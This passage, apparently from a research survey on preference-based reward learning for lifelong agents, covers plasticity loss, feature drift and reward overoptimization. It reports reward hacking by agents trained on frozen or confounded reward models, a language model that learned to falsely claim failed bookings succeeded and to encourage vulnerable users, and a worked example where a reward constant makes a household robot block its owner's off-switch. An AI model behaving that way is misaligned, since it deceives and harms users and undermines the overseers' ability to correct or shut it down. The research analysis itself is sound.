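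The person also says whether each clip is safe, which changes the reward model's training target. If only one clip is safe, its target probability of being preferred is 1. If both are safe and the person simply likes one better, that clip's target might be 0.75. Under the usual formula, a target of 0.75 is met when the clips' total rewards differ by only 1.1, while a target of 1 always pushes the gap wider. The basic version treats two unsafe clips as a tie, so it learns nothing about whether hitting a pothole is better than hitting another car, but a fuller version ranks the dangers.

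In experiments with real users, comparisons led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback given inside the same world model. Adding safety reasons could make the driving safer, but sometimes made it slower or less safe in another way. But the world model and reward model stayed fixed once the agent was driving.

World models also introduce a new source of error, which *RENEW* illustrates with an agent in a maze. If the agent's world model wrongly predicts that it can pass through walls, a judge who wants it to reach the goal quickly may prefer the clip in which it does. The reward model then learns to favor plans that rely on the mistake. *RENEW* avoids this by asking people which clip is more realistic, and it replaces each clip's total reward in the 2017 formula with the probability that the world model assigns to the clip. A lifelong learner would probably need to ask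 both which clip people prefer and which is more realistic, since a judge who is thinking about the goal may not notice that the physics is wrong.

### A value function fitted to an earlier reward

New comparisons can correct a reward model, but the agent acts on its value function, which adjusts more slowly. Suppose a household robot often stands in the kitchen doorway, where the reward model gives it 1 point per step. If each later step counts 0.9 as much as the one before, the value of staying there is 10. The family complains that the robot is in the way, and the refitted reward model gives 0. The correct value is now 0, but with a learning speed α of 0.1, each step in the doorway reduces the estimate by only 1 percent. After 69 steps it is still about 5.

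The opposite change is harder to correct. If the reward model once gave −1 per step in the garden, the robot estimates the garden's value at −10. When the family later wants it to work there and the reward becomes +1, a robot that avoids the garden never receives the new reward, so its estimate stays at −10. Relabeling stored experience, as PEBBLE does, helps in both cases as long as the robot still has recordings of the doorway and the garden.

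Another way to reduce the problem is to keep part of the reward constant. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a human-written reward and use comparisons only to learn a correction to add to it. Suppose the written reward gives 100 to a boat that circles for points and 60 to one that finishes the race, and the judge prefers the boat that finishes. Ordinary training could raise the 60 or lower the 100. Their method favors lowering the 100, because it assumes that written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding some behavior too much. Where the written reward already agrees with the judge, the method pushes the correction toward zero.

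On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the judge was again a program. It also requires someone to write a roughly correct initial reward and supply a tolerable policy to compare the agent's behavior with, which is reasonable for one task but a lot to ask for an agent's whole lifetime.

A network that learns a value function for a changing reward can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had an agent play five Atari games in rotation, switching games every 20 million frames. The agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and its reward was the game score. It usually played fairly well on its first visit to a game. On later visits it learned more slowly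 and typically ended with a worse policy, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving.

When Rainbow returned to a game, it did not relearn it as well as it had learned it the first time, which forgetting alone would not explain. Fewer and fewer of its network's units were active. These units are ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero sends no correction back to the weights feeding it, so the weights changed less on every visit, even though the network's errors stayed large. Giving each unit a partner that responds to the opposite sign reduced the problem, because one of the two is then active for any input other than zero.

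Changes within a single game gave mixed results. When the agent rotated through ten versions of Breakout, it lost plasticity much as it had across games. On versions of Freeway, it recovered faster each time it returned and passed its earlier scores, and on Space Invaders it held steady on all versions but one. Some of the experiments ran for 2 billion steps over 50 days, so each result comes from only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues present them as a demonstration that loss of plasticity can happen. They used scores from the first visits to estimate how an agent that started afresh on each visit would do, instead of running one.

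It can be hard to tell why such an agent has failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) points out that an agent's experience depends on its own actions, so a poor score may come from poor exploration as well as from a network that can no longer learn. When the reward is also learned, an error in the reward model is a third possible cause.

Resetting a network that has lost plasticity and letting it relearn may not work when the reward is a learned model, although it takes only extra training time when the reward is a game score. The reset network is in the same position as the new agents that McKinney and colleagues trained, and the reward model may no longer be good enough to train it. Resetting a lifelong learner would therefore be safe only if a new agent could learn from its reward model.

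The reward model is also a network, so it might lose plasticity or forget old judgments. Abbas and colleagues used game scores as the reward, so their experiment doesn't test whether a learned reward model has these problems. Pan and colleagues describe a standard measure of forgetting, which is an agent's score on a task just after learning it minus its score on that task after the whole sequence. Engineers could apply this to a reward model by setting aside some comparisons from each task and checking later whether the model still predicts them.

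### A reward model that reads the agent's own features

A reward model can take as input either raw observations, such as camera images, or the features that the agent's world model computes from them. Learned features are attractive because they already summarize much of what the agent knows, but they change as the agent learns more.

Suppose in a household robot's first month, feature 41 of its world model is high when toys are in their box and low when they are on the floor. Judges prefer clips in which the robot puts the toys away, and the reward model learns to output twice the value of feature 41. Over the next two years, the world model trains on many more rooms and people. This training improves prediction but does not keep each feature's meaning fixed. By year two, other features track the toys, and feature 41 is high when the room is empty of people.

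| Situation | Feature 41, month one | Reward, month one | Feature 41, year two | Reward, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys in their box, family in the room | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Toys on the floor, nobody in the room | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The reward model is unchanged, but the robot now receives nine times as much reward for an empty, untidy room as for a tidy one with the family in it.

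The old comparisons can make this worse. If the system stored each judged clip as a list of features, then a judge's choice in month one is recorded as a preference for a clip with feature 41 at 0.9 over one with it at 0.1. In year two, 0.9 means an empty room and 0.1 an occupied one, so training on the old choice teaches the robot to prefer being alone. If the system kept the original video instead, it could recompute the features with the current world model and refit the reward model to them. This takes fairly little compute, because judges see such a small part of an agent's behavior. The system would have to do it again whenever the world model had changed enough to matter, and someone would have to decide when that was.

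A reward model that reads camera images avoids the problem, since toys in a box look much the same in year two as in month one. But it has to learn what a toy is from the comparisons, without using what the robot already knows. It also fails if someone replaces the camera. A robot that plans using compressed features would have to turn each imagined plan back into images before the reward model could score it.

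Researchers have built both kinds of reward model and avoided the drift by keeping the features fixed. Rahtz and colleagues gave their reward model predicted images. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave theirs the world model's internal state, but they finished training the world model before anyone compared clips. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which teaches a robot one task after another inside a world model, predicts rewards from internal features and freezes the part of the network that computes them. Freezing works well for a limited series of tasks, but a lifelong learner would have to represent everything it met later using features it had learned early on.

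Peter de Blanc described a philosophical version of this problem in 2011, before any of these systems existed. He considered agents whose goals refer to the objects and states in their own model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, the old goal may have no clear meaning in the new terms, and the agent can't plan until it has found one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He looked for ways to carry the goal over by matching parts of the old model with parts of the new one, and he tried them on small examples. The household robot's case is in one way more dangerous, because neither the robot nor its owners would have any sign that the goal needed translating. Feature 41 always has some value and the reward model always returns a number, so the goal never becomes undefined.

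### People whose preferences change

Torne and colleagues found that their judges became stricter as the toast robot improved. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the robot, and a reward model fitted to all their past answers adjusts slowly. Suppose a robot's owner chose coffee over tea in 300 comparisons and then switched to tea. After 100 new comparisons that all favor tea, the Bradley–Terry formula still predicts a 75 percent chance that the owner will choose coffee. The prediction falls to 50 percent only after 300 new answers.

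A user can correct the robot in one sentence by telling it "I drink tea now." Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built language-model agents that learn from such corrections. Each agent keeps written notes about its user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks before it acts. If the user corrects it afterwards, the agent revises the notes.

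Once preferences start to change, an agent that never uses corrections provably keeps making mistakes on a constant fraction of requests. An agent that updates after the first mistake following each change makes at most one mistake per change, so 10 changes over 10,000 requests would lead to at most 10 mistakes. Asking questions beforehand can't replace corrections, because an agent that confidently remembers an outdated preference has no reason to ask. The proof assumes that a single correction reveals the right action and that preferences change in sudden steps.

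In tests on household tasks and online shopping, agents with both kinds of feedback learned faster than agents with only one kind or with no memory, and they adapted quickly when the simulated users' preferences shifted. These agents have no reward model. A new written note completely replaces an outdated one, whereas a new comparison does not replace older ones. A system could drop its oldest comparisons, as the 2017 Atari system did, but it would then lose judgments that still hold. Run and Ding (2026) add in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return, as it would for an owner who drinks tea only in winter. They discuss agents that keep their weights fixed and adapt by consulting a record of past experience. They propose testing whether the agent recovers after a change, ignores outdated evidence, and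 reuses old evidence when it applies again. These tests would suit reward models equally well.

The agent may also cause a person's preferences to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this by treating those preferences as part of the environment's state, which the agent's actions can alter.

A made-up example of a cooking robot illustrates the incentive. Its owner rates good home cooking 5 and failed dishes 0, and the robot succeeds half the time, so it earns an average of 2.5 per day. The owner at first rates instant noodles 1, but after 30 days of eating only noodles, the owner gets used to them and rates them 4. The robot never fails at noodles, so it then earns 4 per day.

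| What the robot does | Total reward over a week | Total reward over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to cook well | 17.5 | 912.5 |
| Serves only noodles | 7 | 1,370 |

If people keep judging the robot and the reward model keeps tracking their judgments, the robot will end up favoring the noodles. Collecting more comparisons would not prevent this, because the owner's new answers are sincere. The robot could follow the owner's original preferences instead, but then it would also ignore every genuine change of taste.

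Carroll and colleagues show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for influencing people in ways they may not want. They compare eight definitions of what the agent should aim for, and find that each one either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious. Limiting how far ahead the agent optimizes helps in part, which is consistent with the weekly totals, but an agent with long-term projects has to look much further ahead than a week. This is a formal analysis illustrated with examples, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often an agent in a real home would find and follow it.

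### The experiment nobody has run

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have kept one agent learning from human preference comparisons across many tasks for a long time. The closest experiments each lack an important part of this setup.

| Experiment | What the agent learns from | Series of tasks | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney and colleagues | A program's comparisons | No | The reward model, while the new agent trains |
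| Abbas and colleagues | Game scores | Yes, repeated | The scoring rules of each game |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | People's comparisons, with reasons | No | The world model and the reward model, once the agent is driving |
| *Dream to Remember* | Signals of success on each task | Yes | The part of the world model that computes features |
| Liang and colleagues | Answers and corrections from simulated users | Yes | Everything except the agent's notes |

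*Dream to Remember* comes closest in form to a lifelong reinforcement learner, since its robot learns tasks in sequence and rehearses the old ones in imagination. But a person has to define success for each task, and a separate network then learns to recognize it. Imagined runs end when this network's confidence in success exceeds 90 percent, partly so that the robot can't keep collecting reward after it has finished. The researchers trained no reward model for a second, less accurate world model because they judged that a policy could not safely optimize inside it. An agent that planned its whole life in imagination would need a much better world model than this second one.

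Researchers could run a first test without people or a robot. They could take the rotation of Atari games, hide the scores from the agent, and train a single reward model throughout on a program's comparisons of clips. Comparing this agent with one trained on the true scores would show how much of any decline came from the network and how much from the learned reward. At each return to a game, the researchers could also freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it, as McKinney and colleagues did, to see whether an agent could still learn that game from it. The test would be slow, judging by the 50 days that some of Abbas and colleagues' experiments took, but it would need only existing methods.

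## Experiments that optimize a learned reward too far

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. Some of these agents eventually learned to exploit the reward model. The new agents that McKinney and colleagues trained did badly from early on, because few comparisons covered a beginner's behavior.

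### Frozen reward models in Atari games

To fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method, Ibarz and colleagues added recordings of an expert game tester playing each of nine Atari games. An agent that explores at random rarely does anything worth comparing in games where points are hard to reach, and a person choosing between clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

The agent began by imitating the recordings. The judge, usually a program with access to the score, then compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's play, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the answers with the 2017 formula. Over the next 50 million steps, the judge made up to 6,300 more comparisons, less and less often. In some runs, a program also paired each early clip with one of the expert's and marked the expert's clip as better. Like PEBBLE, the agent learned from stored experience,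 with rewards assigned by the latest reward model.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are hardest to find, agents without the recordings made no progress. The table gives average scores in six of the games. Both types of agent had the recordings, and the learned rewards came from the synthetic judge.

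| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and earns far more for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, partly because comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another. A judge comparing a clip worth 10 points with a better one gives the same answer whether the better clip is worth 11 points or 100.

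Human judges did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

In the frozen test, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch on the fixed reward model from the best synthetic run of each game. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

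When comparisons continued during training, the judge saw such behavior as soon as it became common, and the judge's next answers corrected the reward model. Scores still dipped at times, especially when the judge made mistakes, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. This is good evidence for continuing the comparisons, at least in games where a 1.7-second clip is long enough to show the exploit.

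### True reward and distance from the starting policy

The Atari results show that the true reward can collapse, but they give no rule for when it will. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for one in language models. Fitting such a rule takes far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which always picked whichever of two responses it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized responses against a smaller model and used the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward.

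They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the small model picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. To compare amounts of optimization, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the quantity that Ziegler and colleagues penalized, the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its original one. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9. The square root of the KL divergence serves as the distance d. The true reward, counted from zero at the starting policy, followed

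R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast errors in the reward model eat into the gain.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves on the data, so the formulas describe the results but don't explain them. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences with no separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. The rise and fall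 are therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

An example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4, shows how the reinforcement learning formula behaves:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, so the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is always e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so the agent cannot tell from its training signal that the true reward has peaked.

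One question from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge." The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge and the large model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the large model scored it above the sponge. The large model, which stands in for human judgment, evidently makes errors too, and the curves don't account for them. Gao and colleagues write that the gap between what judges choose and what people actually want is a further source of overoptimization, which their experiments leave out.

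They trace the curves to two effects. The first is noise in the reward model's score. If the score is the true reward plus random noise of equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. This noise wastes half of the optimization but never makes the true reward fall. The fall probably comes from the second effect, in which optimization produces responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better among the responses that the judge compared, the reward model may favor absurdly long ones.

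Larger reward models had a smaller β. If β in the invented example fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would move from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3, and its height would rise from 1.8 to 3.1. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave substantially better results.

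### Distance for an agent that starts from nothing

Nobody has fitted these curves to an agent that learns from scratch for years, so we can only infer what distance would mean for it. Unlike a language model, it has no sensible starting policy to stay near. Suppose an Atari agent starts by choosing randomly among 18 actions and eventually becomes certain which to take at each step. Each step then adds ln 18, or 2.9, to the KL divergence from its starting policy, and a minute of play at 15 steps per second adds about 2,600. Best-of-60,000 selection reached only 10 for a whole response. The tasks differ, so α and β would differ too, but a limit strict enough to prevent overoptimization might also prevent the agent from learning to play.

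Distance from the original policy also includes harmless changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behavior. A household robot that learned the layout of a new house would be further from its original policy but not obviously more dangerous.

In the language-model experiments, the judge compared responses written by the starting policy, so distance from that policy was also distance from the behavior the reward model had learned about. In a lifelong learner these two distances would differ, and the distance from judged behavior probably matters more. An agent could be very far from its random beginnings and still have a trustworthy reward if judges had recently compared behavior like its current behavior. Its designers would then need to limit how far its behavior moved between batches of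 comparisons. This fits the Atari results, in which lasting reward hacking appeared only after the comparisons stopped.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Limiting movement between batches works best if behavior changes gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that behavior can also change abruptly. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood sugar control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each reward and measured the true reward.

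In one traffic simulation, agents were meant to shorten commutes but were rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car from the on-ramp by slightly slowing the traffic on the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute much longer because some passengers never got onto the highway.

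In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of these the drop came suddenly at some network size, with little sign of it in the earlier trend. In most cases, the flawed reward was still positively correlated with the true one, so checking the correlation would have reassured a designer. Longer training on Riverraid also lowered the true reward after first raising it, and finer control over acceleration in a traffic simulation lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

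These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models had already learned abilities from text. Pan's agents learned their behavior from the reward, as a lifelong learner would. However, people wrote the rewards in Pan's experiments, and the errors in them did not change. A learned reward that judges kept correcting might not lead to the same sharp drops in true reward, but none of these experiments tested that.

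Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the failures without using the true reward. A person first approved a policy with acceptable, though not the best, performance. A program then raised an alarm if another policy's choices differed too much from those of the trusted one. The researchers measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by guessing. Results ranged from 45 to 89 percent, and each of the three detectors fell below 60 percent on at least one task. A lifelong learner would also gain skills that its trusted policy lacked, so if it had learned to cook since someone last approved it, cooking would set off the alarm.

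### Accurate predictions and the wrong goal

A reward model can predict nearly all of a judge's choices and still train an agent to behave wrongly, because it may rely on something that accompanies good behavior without being part of it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. A program used the true reward to make 52,326 comparisons, and the researchers checked each reward model on held-out comparisons, then trained agents on it.

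| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore predict the judge's choices by scoring a spoon higher the closer it was to the back of the head. Suppose a spoon 10 centimeters in front of the mouth scores −10 and one at the mouth scores 0. A spoon 10 centimeters behind the mouth then scores +10, so the robot gets more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding the person. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model gave the spinning arm an average total of 45, compared with 3.4 for an arm trained to reach its targets,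 so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the reinforcement learning.

The reward model for the reaching task received the arm's joint angles and speeds as inputs, although they have no direct bearing on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, performance improved drastically. This fix would not work for an agent that pursues many different goals over its lifetime, because a joint's speed may be irrelevant to reaching a target but essential to carrying a hot drink safely. A reward model that used the features of a rich world model would have many more irrelevant inputs that it could learn to rely on.

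All these comparisons were made before the agents trained, using clips of an expert policy with varying amounts of random error. No clip would have shown a spinning arm because no agent had yet learned to spin. Tien and colleagues recommend asking for feedback repeatedly during training, which would probably have worked here, since a judge could easily see that a spinning arm was not reaching anything.

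### Feedback that the agent can influence

Fresh feedback can also make matters worse if the agent can get approval by misleading the person who gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained it again on the new ratings, until user satisfaction stopped rising.

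The ratings always came from the current model's conversations, so they were never out of date, but harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one setting, users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. They rated replies that mentioned the error poorly, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. When users described a temptation such as drug use, the model learned to encourage it.

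The researchers then made only a small share of the simulated users vulnerable to such encouragement. Even when just 2 percent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from details of their background and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 20 conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of including no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase after training.

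Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a weakness in a small minority of judges. It can't show how often real people reward harmful replies, because all the feedback came from simulated users and was designed to reward such replies. In Ibarz's games, the judge disapproved of the exploit once it appeared, so the next comparisons removed it. Here the exploited users approved, so each new rating strengthened the behavior. A lifelong learner would have far more information about its judges than a chatbot that sees a few lines of background.

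### Penalties, ensembles and more comparisons

In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy because it did not help. At any distance from that policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Stopping early is a good remedy for a language model that will be frozen and released, but not for a lifelong learner, which keeps training.

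PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, also limits the size of each update, as TRPO does. Gao and colleagues observed that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why. A lifelong learner could use the limit because it needs neither a trusted starting policy nor an end to training. But many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy, so the limit would mainly give the judges more time to notice a problem.

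Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes. Suppose three reward models score a new behavior at 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0. An agent trained on their average, about 0.9, would still learn to repeat the behavior, whereas an agent trained on the lowest score would avoid it. An ensemble can run indefinitely, but it protects only against errors that the models don't share. In Tien's feeding task, several models trained on the same clips could all have learned that further back is better. Using the lowest score also tends to penalize anything unfamiliar, which is a serious drawback for an agent that must keep learning new things.

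Collecting more comparisons has no such drawback, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards vary independently around an average with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the average gain can't exceed

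σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more gain unless there are also more comparisons. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. Five hundred times as many comparisons therefore raise the ceiling by only 37 percent, and the useful KL divergence goes from 7.1 to 13.3.

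Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew as √(log M). That curve accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation, compared with at most 80 percent for a curve proportional to √M. A plain logarithmic curve fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward models the two fits were indistinguishable.

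The formula assumes that someone chooses the pairs before knowing anything about their rewards. Comparisons collected as the agent learns are different, because its current behavior shows where the reward model most needs correcting. The paper leaves this case to future work, along with tests on human preferences and on full policy training. The slow growth is therefore a reason for caution about collecting many comparisons in advance, but it may not apply to a lifelong learner that people keep judging.

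### Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to training in rounds. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

This is k times the gain from one stage of length d/k. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. With the invented coefficients used earlier, one round peaks at 1.8 and four rounds would peak at 7.2, at four times the distance. If the formula held for any number of rounds, the peak gain would grow without limit as rounds were added. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds and left the test to others.

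Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, a larger reward model judged the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the policy. Once the first-round policy's KL divergence passed about 200, its true reward collapsed to below its starting value. When every round restarted from the original policy, the true reward after four rounds stayed positive even at high divergence. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version of the method.

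Wolf and colleagues compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the scores of the earlier reward models, or averaging their weights into one network, did no better overall than using the latest model alone. With larger reward models (160 million parameters instead of 70 million), averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as training on the comparisons from all rounds.

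A lifelong learner could pool its comparisons, but each retraining would take more computation as the number of rounds grew. Some old judgments would also go out of date as people's preferences changed, a problem that did not arise with Wolf's fixed judge.

The starting point for each round matters most for a lifelong learner. The most robust method was to discard the policy after each round and retrain from the original language model with the improved reward model. This removes any bad behavior the policy learned from the earlier reward, but a lifelong learner that did the same would lose everything it had learned.

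Continuing from the latest policy, as a lifelong learner would naturally do, worked badly. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and in the third and fourth its average true reward never rose above zero, even though the reward model had new comparisons. Its responses had become less varied over the long training, which left it little room to improve. The penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of each round didn't prevent this. A policy that had already gone wrong became the reference point for the next round. The penalty was very small, though, and a stronger one might have done better.

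Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Results improved steadily from round to round, and more so with the larger reward model, but the method could not recover runs that had badly overoptimized. A lifelong learner could do something similar by saving copies of itself and moving partway back toward an earlier one when judges found a problem. It would lose some of what it had learned since that copy, and the judges would have to notice the problem while it could still be reversed.

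## Mathematical results on what comparisons can determine

More comparisons reduced overoptimization in these experiments but did not eliminate it. Theorists can assume that judges have answered every possible comparison, then work out what the answers still don't determine. But they have to assume a simple world, usually one with a finite number of situations, which the agent observes fully, and rules that never change.

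### The missing constant

Adding the same constant c to a reward model's output at every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length, as with the 2 extra points per step in Knox's example.

In a life that never ends, this does no harm. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent collects an extra

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

whatever it does. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, every policy gains 50 points and their ranking stays the same.

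Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a fixed number to each situation. Adding a constant is the simplest case, because if Φ equals k everywhere, the addition is −(1 − γ)k on every step. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires Φ to be zero wherever the agent's run is over. If the run can end, Φ can't have the same nonzero value everywhere, and adding a constant can change which behavior is best.

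Suppose a household robot receives an average reward of 0.1 per step, and its owner is about to switch it off permanently, after which it would receive nothing. It could block the switch, but judges dislike this so much that it would lose 30 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 100 times the average reward, or 10 points.

| Constant added to every step | Value of staying on | Value after the cost of blocking | Best choice |
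|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −20 | Let the owner switch it off |
| +0.5 | 60 | 30 | Block the switch |
| −0.5 | −40 | −70 | Get switched off as soon as possible |

All three reward models predict the same answers to every comparison of equally long clips. Designers could remove the constant's effect by having the reward model score the time the robot is switched off, since c would then apply to those steps too. Judges would have to compare clips of the robot working with clips of it standing idle in a cupboard. If they preferred the working clips, as they probably would, their answers would directly give the robot a reason to stay on.

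A large constant also makes learning harder in practice, even in tasks that never end. At γ = 0.99, a constant of 1 adds 100 to every value the agent estimates, while the differences between its actions may be much smaller. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average reward from the reward at every step, which makes standard methods robust to any constant and helps more as γ approaches 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centering completely removed the harm from a large constant. But centering also sets the zero point, so if being switched off counts as zero, a robot with centered rewards would prefer to be switched off whenever its prospects were worse than average.

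### The missing scale

Comparisons also don't determine the size of the reward unless the judge's reliability is known. Skalse and colleagues multiply each clip's total reward in the 2017 formula by β, which measures how consistently the judge picks the better clip. The original formula sets β to 1. If a judge picks clip A over clip B 73 percent of the time, β could be 1 and the reward gap 1, or β could be 2 and the gap 0.5, because the answers determine only the product of β and the gap.

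For an agent with a single source of reward, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, but a lifelong learner would probably have several sources. For example, a robot might be able to tidy the house or explore the attic, with a built-in curiosity reward of 0.6 for each step of exploring. Judges who compare one-step clips pick tidying 73 percent of the time. The learned rewards in the table all fit those answers, the second assuming β is 2.

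| Learned reward: tidying, exploring | Total with curiosity: tidying, exploring | Best in an endless life | Best if it can switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.6 | Tidy | Tidy |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | Explore | Explore |
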